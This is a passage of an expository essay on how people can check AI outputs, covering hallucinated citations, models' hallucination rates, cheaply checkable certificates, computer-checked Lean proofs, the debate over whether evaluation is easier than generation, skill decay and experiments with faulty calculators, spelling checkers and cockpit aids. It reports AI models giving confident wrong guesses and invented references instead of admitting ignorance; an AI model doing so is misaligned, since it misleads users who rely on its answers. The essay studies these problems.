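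Scientific papers have no opposing side to check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references added in 2025 were to works that do not exist. These fake references were most common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. A reader can check a reference in about a minute, but a paper may contain fifty, and each reader may assume that the authors or reviewers have already checked them.

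Lawyers who use specialised tools still need to check the answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. Those rates are from older systems, and a hallucination in a legal answer may not be an invented case.

Looking up a citation also shows only whether the decision exists. Someone who understands the law has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument that cites it. According to Vaquill AI, lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted invented cases from a filing but left the statements of law that the cases had supported, and the court refused to accept this as a correction. A search could expose the invented cases, which were errors in stored facts, but checking the statements of law required legal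 training.

### Searches that mislead

The tenant can check the terms of the contract by opening the lease, which is the agreed text. Most facts in the news have no such document, so a person who wants to check a claim searches for it online, as media literacy teachers often recommend. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments and found that searching made people more likely to believe false news articles.

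Aslett and colleagues also used a browser extension to record what people saw when they searched. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality information. Reliable outlets may pay little attention to a false story, at least at first, so that a search for it mostly finds other unreliable sites repeating it. The researchers call this gap in reliable coverage a data void. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so it seems to have made many articles more believable whether or not they were true.

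Unlike the lawyer in *Fletcher*, these participants did check, but they often did not find an independent second record. Ten sites that copied one false report are no more independent than a file and its synchronised copy. Readers have to judge where the sites got their information to recognise this, which takes more skill than finding a clause in a lease. How hard a fact is to check therefore depends on whether a trustworthy record exists and whether the user knows which one it is.

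AI-generated errors may make such records harder to find. If a published paper cites an invented article, a later search for the article's title can turn up that citation, and a hurried reader may take it as confirmation that the article exists. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to look for the article itself, not mentions of it.

### How often models guess

Leading AI models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a factual question. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share on which it guesses instead of declining to answer. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the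 new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The measure leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the remaining 40 and the other on 4%. The first gives about 84 answers, 24 of them wrong, and admits ignorance 16 times. The second gives about 62 answers, two of them wrong, and admits ignorance 38 times.

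When a model's answer is "I don't know", the user can see the failure, just as the students could see that the folder was locked. A wrong guess looks like the correct answers around it, so a user of the first model who wanted to find all 24 errors would have to look up all 84 answers, even though each might take only a minute.

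## When does checking an inference take the skill that was delegated?

Looking up 84 answers is tedious, but anyone who can search a catalogue can do it. The skill needed to check an inference varies far more. Some inferences can be checked with a single multiplication, while checking others takes years of training. Osano calls these extremes bounded and unbounded checks, and uses this variation to decide which work mathematics students can safely hand to an AI.

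### Substituting an answer back

Osano's main example of a bounded check, a short test that lets the user avoid redoing the work, comes from linear algebra. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a grid of numbers) gives a new vector, which usually points in a different direction. An eigenvector of the matrix is a vector that the multiplication only stretches or shrinks. If $A$ is the matrix, $v$ the eigenvector and $\lambda$ the stretching factor, then $Av = \lambda v$.

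Osano takes the matrix

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

and supposes that an AI gives $(1,-1)$ as the eigenvector for $\lambda = 3$. To find the eigenvectors from scratch, a student has to solve a quadratic equation and then a pair of linear equations for each solution. To test this one, the student only has to multiply:

$$A\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2-1\\1-2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

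The vector should have become three times as long, but it hasn't changed, so the answer is wrong. The vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(3,3)$ and passes the test.

Osano says that a student who could not have produced such a result can still confirm it, but later says that a student who could not construct the eigenvectors cannot run the check. The first statement fits the example better, because the check takes some arithmetic and knowledge of what an eigenvector is, and a student can have both without knowing how to find one. But the student also has to know that the check exists, and a complete beginner may not.

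Osano illustrates unbounded checks with a lake where people want to know how many fish they can catch each year. A simple model is

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=rP\left(1-\frac{P}{K}\right)-H,$$

where $P$ is the stock of fish, $r$ its growth rate, $K$ the largest stock the lake can support and $H$ the yearly catch. The stock grows fastest when it is half of $K$, and it then adds $rK/4$ a year, which is the largest catch it can replace. If the lake can support 10,000 tonnes and $r$ is 0.4, that makes 1,000 tonnes a year.

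An AI asked for a sustainable catch may well return this figure. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone can repeat it. But if $r$ is really 0.36, the stock never grows by more than 900 tonnes a year, and a catch of 1,000 tonnes shrinks it every year until no fish are left. Even if both estimates are exact, a single bad winter could push the stock below half of $K$, where it can no longer replace the catch. Osano recommends a range below the maximum, with the assumptions stated. To see that the single figure is dangerous, a reader has to ask whether the survey data are good enough and whether the model is the right one, the same questions a fisheries scientist has to answer when building a model. Osano adds that checking can take more skill than doing the work, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

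Some short tests can refute an answer but not confirm it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) imagine a calculator that gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. Working out only the last digit gives 7, so 137 passes, although 138 would have failed. Osano's list of bounded checks includes a similar test, checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Estimation, the usual check on a calculator, has the same limit.

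### Exceptions in both directions

Whether an answer is stored or derived and whether it is cheap or costly to check are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | The notice period in a lease that the tenant has at home | A baptism date found only in a handwritten parish register abroad |
| Inference | 8,633 = 89 × 97 | The advice to end the lease now |

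Someone factoring 8,633 by hand would try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. The baptism date is a stored fact, but checking it may take a journey and the ability to read old handwriting, perhaps in Latin.

The other two combinations are probably much more common. A stored fact takes much effort to check only when its record is hard to get or read, whereas an inference has a bounded check only if the problem has a suitable structure or somebody has built a test for it. Osano expects AI to be most tempting for work that has no such test, and gives ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument as examples. In mathematics, the last example became outdated in 2026, because AI systems now deliver research-level arguments in a form that a computer can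 check.

### Certificates

Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,633 is a prime number. If the answer is a bare "no", they have to do the divisions themselves to check it. If the answer is "no, because it is 89 × 97", they can check it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra material that comes with an answer and makes a bounded check possible. The check works however the AI found the factors, even by a lucky guess.

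In a large class of problems called NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, a courier may want to know whether a round trip through 30 towns can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. There are about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ possible round trips, far too many to try one by one. But if an AI proposes a trip of 940 kilometres, the courier only has to add up 30 distances.

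A courier who asked for the shortest trip can confirm that the proposed one is 940 kilometres long, but not that no shorter one exists. A certificate supports one exact claim, in this case the trip's length, and the user may have wanted a stronger one.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is meant to let readers confirm a theorem without discovering it themselves. Even so, Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1995, took months of painstaking work to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The readers had to be specialists, because a written proof leaves out many steps that an expert can fill in.

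*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. This checking suits language models, which make many mistakes. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it does no harm if a model hallucinates part of a proof, because the checker rejects the attempt and the model has to try again.

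In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote it with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that Alpöge admits to "little mastery" of the advanced theory used in the decisive steps. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

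On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checking program had accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the broadcaster NPR that nobody understood the proof, but expressed more confidence in it than in "any proof I have ever encountered".

Specialists needed months to check 129 pages, while a computer checked 17 million lines in less than half an hour. The difference is that no step in the formal proof requires judgement. The person who runs the checker needs to know how to use the software, but not the number theory that went into the proof. If Claude had delivered the same argument only as 250,000 pages of prose, perhaps nobody would have checked it.

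Formal proofs can also certify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library a huge number of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can only find crashes among the inputs it tries, whereas the new proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

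The certificates total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Trying to prove that nothing could go wrong also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a security hole in the widely used library libexpat.

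### Is it the right statement?

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that is the statement they wanted. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts customers' names, and asks an AI to prove that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because it only has the requirement the company wrote.

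The proofs about the 123 libraries are limited in a similar way. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls on a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled test programs would end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank rectangle could meet that standard. The proofs also hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they do not cover the same library compiled for another kind of chip. Claude proved a stronger result about zlib, a method of compressing data, by showing that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to the published specification. A user of that proof has to rely on the specification and on its translation into formal language.

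In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that when proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification (the exact statement of what a program should do) and choosing the model and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the examples from mathematics support it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, warns that AI-written code has to pass certain tests before anyone can rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. In a passage of the guide quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network, Buzzard reports that 290 results have Lean code and that in about 38 of them the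 code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main result in its code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

The Riemann proof does not have this problem. The definition of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory and in Lean had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that volunteers put this definition in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. They also considered the possibility of a bug in the checker. Lean has had one that could let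 a false proof through. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

Checking still took expertise, but there was much less to check. A few specialists vetted a short definition, and everyone else can reuse their work. The tenant can't get similar help, because there is no formal definition of a good time to move, and any rule precise enough for a computer would leave out things the tenant cares about.

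In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) proposes a weaker substitute for formal proofs in fields that lack them. Ma argues that authors start with something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions and turn it into prose, so every reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the network. Ma suggests publishing the network alongside the paper as a "blueprint", so that readers can examine one link at a time. The author would do this work once and save every later reader time.

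A blueprint of the advice to end the lease might contain three claims: the duty to pay rent ends in two months if the tenant gives notice today, similar flats will be cheaper by then, and the tenant has no reason to stay near the present address. The tenant can check the first claim against the lease, and knows more about the third than the assistant does. Checking the second still takes knowledge of the local market. The tenant also can't tell from the list what it leaves out, such as the cost of moving. Ma accepts that blueprints make an argument easier to inspect but do not certify it.

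### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Researchers disagree about how often checking is easier than doing. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many domains. He hoped to train AI systems on human judgements of their work, including work the judges couldn't do themselves. His examples include sports fans, who can recognise a great move they could never make, and shoppers, who can compare two smartphones but couldn't build one. Employers also spend much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

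Jason Wei, another AI researcher, made the more qualified claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that checking an answer is faster than producing it for some tasks but not others. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. An essay full of factual claims or a proposal for a new diet takes longer to check than to produce. Wei also observed that writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance can make checking easier.

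John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued the opposite case in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), partly by using the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that is sure to stop, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The programmer can choose a program that is easy to understand, while the checker has to handle any program they are given. Another of Wentworth's 2022 essays uses the example of portable air conditioners with a single hose, which blow indoor air out of the window and so draw warm air into the home from outside. Buyers rate these machines highly because they feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't notice the warm air coming in elsewhere.

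Certificates answer part of Wentworth's objection. A client can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it stops, and checking the proof is quick. The programmer's freedom to choose then helps the checker, because the programmer can choose a program that has such a proof. This works only where someone can state the requirement exactly, so it does not help the tenant or the person buying an air conditioner.

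Much of the remaining disagreement arises because checks serve different purposes. Leike wanted a training signal, which can be useful even if it is often wrong. A judge who picks the better of two answers 80% of the time will push a model in the right direction over thousands of comparisons, at least if the mistakes are random. The tenant has only one recommendation to judge, so a one-in-five chance of judging it wrongly is a serious risk. Mistakes that all go the same way, like those of the air conditioner buyers, are also a problem for training.

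Leike's examples also compare the effort a person needs to evaluate something with the effort a person needs to produce it. Delegating to an AI changes that comparison, because production then takes much less human effort. Reviewing a scientific paper has always taken less time than writing one, and Ma argues that the effort of writing used to keep many poor papers out of circulation. People can now use AI to produce a plausible paper with little effort, but checking one takes nearly as much effort as before. Evaluation can therefore be easier than generation in Leike's sense and still take up nearly all of the human effort.

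Experiments on language models partly support both camps. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that models could verify some answers they could not generate. But when the same models were given a wrong answer while solving a problem, they often adopted it, even though they had correctly rejected it when asked only to judge it. In one kind of logic problem this happened 93% to 100% of the time. A person who has recognised an answer as wrong would probably be less likely to use it. But the result does mean that having one AI check another's answer is of little use if the verdict does not affect what happens next.

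### What weak skills do to checking

If unbounded checks take the skill needed for the work, people with less of that skill should do worse at them. Annie and John Selden tested this in a small study of how students check proofs, *Validations of proofs considered as texts* (2003). They asked eight mathematics undergraduates to judge whether four arguments by other students proved the theorem that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then $n$ is a multiple of 3. Only one of the arguments did. The students' first judgements were right 46% of the time, no better than chance.

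One of the faulty arguments started from the assumption that $n$ is a multiple of 3, so $n = 3m$ and $n^2 = 9m^2 = 3(3m^2)$, which is also a multiple of 3. Every line is correct, but the argument proves the converse of the theorem. Students who check it line by line will find nothing wrong unless they also compare it with the statement they were supposed to prove. According to Osano, undergraduates may rely on surface features such as format, symbols or an air of authority. Language models reproduce these features very well.

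By the end of the interviews, after the students had gone back over the arguments, 81% of their judgements were right. So they had much of the knowledge they needed but had not used it at first. The percentages are rough because the study covered only eight students and four arguments, and it did not compare weaker students with stronger ones. It shows that mathematics students can judge short proofs poorly on a first reading, and that some of their errors come from reading too quickly rather than from inability.

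Poor checkers may also fail to realise that they need help. Osano cites a review of reading research that found only a weak correlation between how well students thought they had understood technical material and how well they had. In the best-known work on this problem, *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. The lowest-scoring quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning attributed this to people needing the same skills to do a task well as to recognise when it has been done well.

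Critics replied that much of this pattern would appear even if weak performers had no special blindness. Test scores and self-ratings are only loosely related, and most people rate themselves above average. Suppose that everyone's self-rating $s$ depends on their true percentile $p$ in the same way, apart from random error:

$$s = 65 + 0.3\,(p-50).$$

People in the bottom quarter have an average percentile of 12.5 and rate themselves at about 54, 41 points too high. People in the top quarter have an average of 87.5 and rate themselves at about 76, 11 points too low. This looks much like Kruger and Dunning's result, although the same formula applies to everyone. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar argument in 2002. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people using methods that avoid the problem, and concluded that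 the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. In 2021, Rachel Jansen and colleagues found in larger samples that low performers were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were correct, so part of the original explanation may be right.

The criticism doesn't affect another of Kruger and Dunning's findings, which is closer to checking an AI's work. Some weeks after the grammar test, they gave the highest and lowest scorers five tests completed by other participants and asked how many answers were right in each. The lowest scorers judged less accurately. This comparison didn't use self-ratings, so their loose link to scores can't explain the result. The groups were small, but the finding fits Osano's account of unbounded checks. People who don't know a grammatical rule will miss violations of it in anyone's writing, including an AI's.

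In the formula above, the weakest performers see themselves as slightly above average. So even if they are no more deluded than anyone else, they would see little reason to get a second opinion, though they need one most.

### Does delegating wear the skill away?

People who can check an AI's reasoning today may lose the ability if they stop doing that reasoning themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skills through routine work, so without it they get worse at monitoring and taking over. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

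Osano applies this to mathematics and calls it "verification instability". The plan for AI to generate and humans to verify relies on human skills that the plan may weaken. Bounded checks are much less affected. Someone who has not searched for an eigenvector in ten years can still check one by multiplying the matrix by it, but judging whether a fishery model is suitable takes knowledge that people mostly get from building and testing models. Osano therefore advises students to learn to do a kind of work before delegating it, and to delegate only what they can verify independently.

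Bainbridge was concerned with experienced operators who lose a skill, but students may never acquire it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group could use an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4, a second had a version that gave hints and was designed not to reveal the answers, and a third had no AI. The ordinary interface raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and the hint version by 127%. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary interface scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without AI, and those who had used the hint version scored about the same as that group.

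The harm therefore depended on how students got help. Those with the ordinary interface could ask for a solution and copy it, while those who received hints still had to do much of the reasoning. Osano warns against giving too much weight to one short study at secondary level. The exam also measured how well students solved problems, so lower scores are only indirect evidence that they would be worse at finding mistakes. A direct test would be to give each group worked solutions containing errors and count how many they catch.

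## What did calculators, spelling checkers and cockpit aids show?

Experiments with rigged calculators come close to such a test, though they don't compare ways of learning. Researchers measure people's mathematical skill, show them wrong answers, and count how many react. Others have done similar work with spelling checkers and with cockpit systems that advise pilots.

### Calculators that gave false answers

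*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) describes three studies in which American students worked through mathematics problems with an optional on-screen calculator. The students thought they were testing a tutoring program. In the first study, the researchers programmed the calculator to add 15% to two of the six answers for half of the 240 students. For 1,994 − 1,942 it displayed 60 instead of 52, and for 6,766 ÷ 12 it displayed 648 instead of 563.83.

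Few students reacted to the false answers. LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious of an answer if they retyped the whole problem, or if they saw the false answer but entered the correct one. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 counted as suspicious, as did 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. When invited to comment at the end, only four of the 120 students reported any suspicion.

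In the second study, with 120 students, the calculator added 120% to the same two answers, which turned 52 into 114. It also gave −63 instead of 63 for −9 × −7, and 3.45 instead of 0.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. The third study, with 122 students, repeated the second but offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. The table shows the share of calculator users who became suspicious of each answer.

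| Problem | False answer, study 1 | Suspicious, study 1 | False answer, studies 2 and 3 | Suspicious, study 2 | Suspicious, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 60 | 21% | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 648 | 7% | 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | – | – | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | – | – | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

Almost nobody entered a problem twice when the calculator worked properly, so re-entering one is a fair sign that a student doubted the answer. Re-entering the problem could not settle the doubt, however, because the rigged calculator gave the same false answer every time. The count of repeated entries also leaves out students who felt uneasy about an answer but accepted it anyway.

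Knowledge of the world helped some students. Half of them saw the first two problems in the table as bare numbers, and the other half saw them as short stories that asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. An answer of 114 is implausible as an age, and in the second and third studies students were more likely to be suspicious if they saw the stories. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that the larger error had no clear effect on students who saw only the numbers.

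Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were also more likely to become suspicious in all three studies, but they were no less likely to use the calculator in the first place. In Arango-Muñoz's terms, numeracy helped with the endorsement problem but not with the selection problem. Students who became suspicious of the false subtraction answer still used the calculator about as often as the others for the next three problems.

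The gift cards seem to have made students in the third study try harder, since they did better on the numeracy test, but they were not significantly more suspicious overall. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher pay reduced overreliance. The gift-card prize was small, and nobody had given the students a reason to think that checking the calculator would improve their score.

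The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* defends the students on the grounds that nothing serious depended on their answers, people have no particular reason to suspect a calculator, and they can't stop to decide whether to trust every tool. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a calculator fails once in a million sums and a quick check takes five seconds. Someone who checked every answer would spend about 1,400 hours for each failure they caught.

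But most wrong answers on real calculators come from the user pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation, and LaCour and colleagues meant their false answers to represent these mistakes too. If someone mistypes one sum in a hundred, the same five-second check takes about eight minutes per mistake caught. It can therefore be sensible to check the answer on the screen even when you trust the device completely.

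### Estimation as a cheap check

The quick check is usually an estimate. To estimate 6,766 ÷ 12, a student can round the numbers to 7,000 and 10, and get 700. This is 24% too high, but close enough to rule out a wrong answer of 1,240. It doesn't rule out a wrong answer of 648, and may even make it look right.

How good does an estimate have to be? Let $T$ be the true answer and $(1+f)T$ the false one, so that $f$ is 0.15 in the first study and 1.2 in the others. Suppose the student knows that their estimate $E$ is wrong by at most a fraction $d$ of the true answer. The true answer can then be no larger than $E/(1-d)$, and the student can reject anything above that. In the worst case the estimate is itself too high, at $(1+d)T$. The student is therefore certain to catch the error only if

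$$1+f > \frac{1+d}{1-d}, \quad\text{which means}\quad d < \frac{f}{2+f}.$$

The estimate has to be within 7% of the true value to guarantee catching an answer that is 15% too high, but only within about 37% for one that is 120% too high.

Estimation requires understanding what division does and having a sense of the size of numbers, but not the ability to do long division. Like other bounded checks, it can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, and it misses small errors. Some checks require even less knowledge. A student who knows that half of something is smaller than the whole can reject 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9, and one who knows the rule for signs can reject −63 when the answer should be positive.

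Most of the students who used the calculator for 0.5 × 0.9 still accepted 3.45. Some may not have known the principle, but LaCour and colleagues note that many had earlier multiplied by 0.15 to find 15% of a number, so they should have known that 0.5 × 0.9 is half of 90%. According to earlier research they cite, students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it. A student who doesn't estimate first has to rely on a wrong answer looking odd enough to notice.

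An estimate also can't show users that they have misunderstood the problem. The second and third studies included the expression −5.25², for which the calculator worked properly. By convention, the number is squared before the minus sign is applied, so the answer is about −27.6. Only 7 of 120 students and 9 of 122 got this right. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself and gave a positive answer, which would have agreed with any estimate of its size.

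### A spelling checker that missed errors

A calculator gives an answer only when someone asks for one, but a spelling and grammar checker works through a whole text, so its user may assume that a sentence with no coloured line under it is correct.

In a 2005 experiment, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. The checker was on for 37 students and off for the other 28. The letter contained five errors that the software marked, five correct passages that it marked as wrong, and five errors that it missed, such as "role" in place of "roll". The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on university admission tests.

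With the checker on, both the stronger and the weaker writers corrected more of the errors that it marked, and the weaker writers did as well as the stronger ones. But both groups did much worse on the false alarms with the checker on, because they followed its suggestions and spoiled correct text, and the stronger writers had no advantage there either.

With the software off, the stronger writers found far more of the errors that the checker doesn't flag than the weaker writers did. The stronger writers left about twice as many of these errors in the letter when the software was on, and did no better than the weaker writers. The most likely explanation is that they stopped looking, since the stronger writers' results without the software show that they had the skill to find these errors.

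The false alarms don't show this as clearly. A student without the software can leave a correct sentence alone because nobody has questioned it, yet may not know enough grammar to overrule a program that marks it as wrong. Some students may have accepted the bad suggestions because they trusted the software, and others because they couldn't tell that the suggestions were wrong.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported error totals for 33 undergraduates. Without the software, the stronger writers averaged 5 errors and the weaker ones 12.3. With it, they averaged 16 and 17. These last two averages exceed the 15 planted items, so the totals apparently include other mistakes. Each average also comes from only about eight students. The loss of the stronger writers' advantage is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

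### Information or advice

Designers of aids for pilots and soldiers have to decide whether an aid should describe the situation, for example by showing which part of an aircraft has ice on it, or recommend what to do. Researchers call the first a status display and the second a command display. The assistant gave the tenant both kinds of answer when it stated the notice period and then recommended leaving.

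The parallel is imperfect because a status display may also contain an inference. Nobody has recorded where the ice is, so the system must infer it from sensor readings. But a pilot can sometimes compare a diagnosis with other evidence about the aircraft, and a recommendation adds another step, from diagnosis to action.

In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury compared the two kinds of aid in a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to fire. Some received information about an aircraft's identity, some a recommendation, and some both. All did better when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance fell least among those who had only the information.

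Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested the same contrast with 27 pilots. Ice on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can cause a stall, in which the iced surface suddenly loses much of its lift. The pilot should lower the nose after a wing stall but raise it after a tailplane stall, so a mistaken diagnosis can lead to an action that makes the stall worse.

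Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had neither. Each flew 20 runway approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives the stall rates in a summary that Sarter co-wrote, with the two displays combined. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

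At 70% reliability, these rates imply an average of

$$0.7 \times 18\% + 0.3 \times 89\% \approx 39\%,$$

which is worse than having no display. If the rates stayed the same, the displays would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match the unaided pilots. In practice they might not stay the same, since pilots might follow a more reliable display more readily and so suffer more when it failed.

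Inaccurate information did more harm when it came as a command or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the kind of icing. Sarter and Schroeder therefore prefer status displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In their summary, however, Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may be better in an emergency such as a stall, when the pilot has to act at once even at the risk of doing the wrong thing.

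Two smaller experiments varied how often the aid was right. In 2002, Scott Galster and colleagues had 24 people search a display for a target using cues that were correct 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Wrong advice again tended to harm performance more than wrong information. In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people choose targets in a simulated military command task. One aid supplied information, and three recommended a choice in different ways.

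When the aids in Rovira's experiment were right 80% of the time, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. Giving people information instead of advice therefore has a limited advantage. People who reason correctly from a false description will still reach a wrong decision unless they check the description against something else.

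The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined the results of 18 experiments on aids that took over more or less of an operator's work. The more an aid did, the better people performed while it worked, and the worse they coped when it failed. They also tended to lose track of the situation. The harm was most likely to appear when aids went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is also the step from status to command.

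Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by whether each effect was statistically significant, which shows the direction of the effects better than their size. They also found that the aids that did the most harm when they failed were the most helpful when they worked. Evidence about advice is also limited. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a study of a ship-collision aid, reports that most earlier research on several influences on how people rely on aids, including reliability and difficulty, used aids in its lower category, which diagnose a situation without recommending an action.

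### Why did wrong advice do more harm?

People may have followed wrong advice because they could not check it. The effect of unfamiliar icing supports this, as does a survey for the same research project, in which 386 airline pilots showed gaps and misconceptions in their understanding of in-flight icing. Of these pilots, 93% relied mainly on sight to detect ice, although they could not see the tailplane and could see little at night. The researchers had sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the pilots who replied may not be typical.

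The other explanation is that the advice stopped people from looking at evidence they could have used. All the pilots could feel the simulator shake the aircraft or its controls much as real icing would. Those without a display avoided a stall 70% of the time, but those with an inaccurate display avoided one only 11% of the time, so the display must have led many of them away from a response they could have chosen on their own. They weren't necessarily careless, because a pilot who can't tell good advice from bad may reasonably follow a system that is usually right.

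The difference between the two displays is harder to explain by inability. Each location of ice called for its own response, so a pilot who knew both procedures could work out the diagnosis from the command and got much the same information from either display. If the command still did more harm, it was probably because it let the pilot act without thinking about where the ice was or noticing that the shaking pointed to a different place. A pilot who did not know the procedures could not have worked out the diagnosis, so some of the extra harm may still reflect a lack of knowledge.

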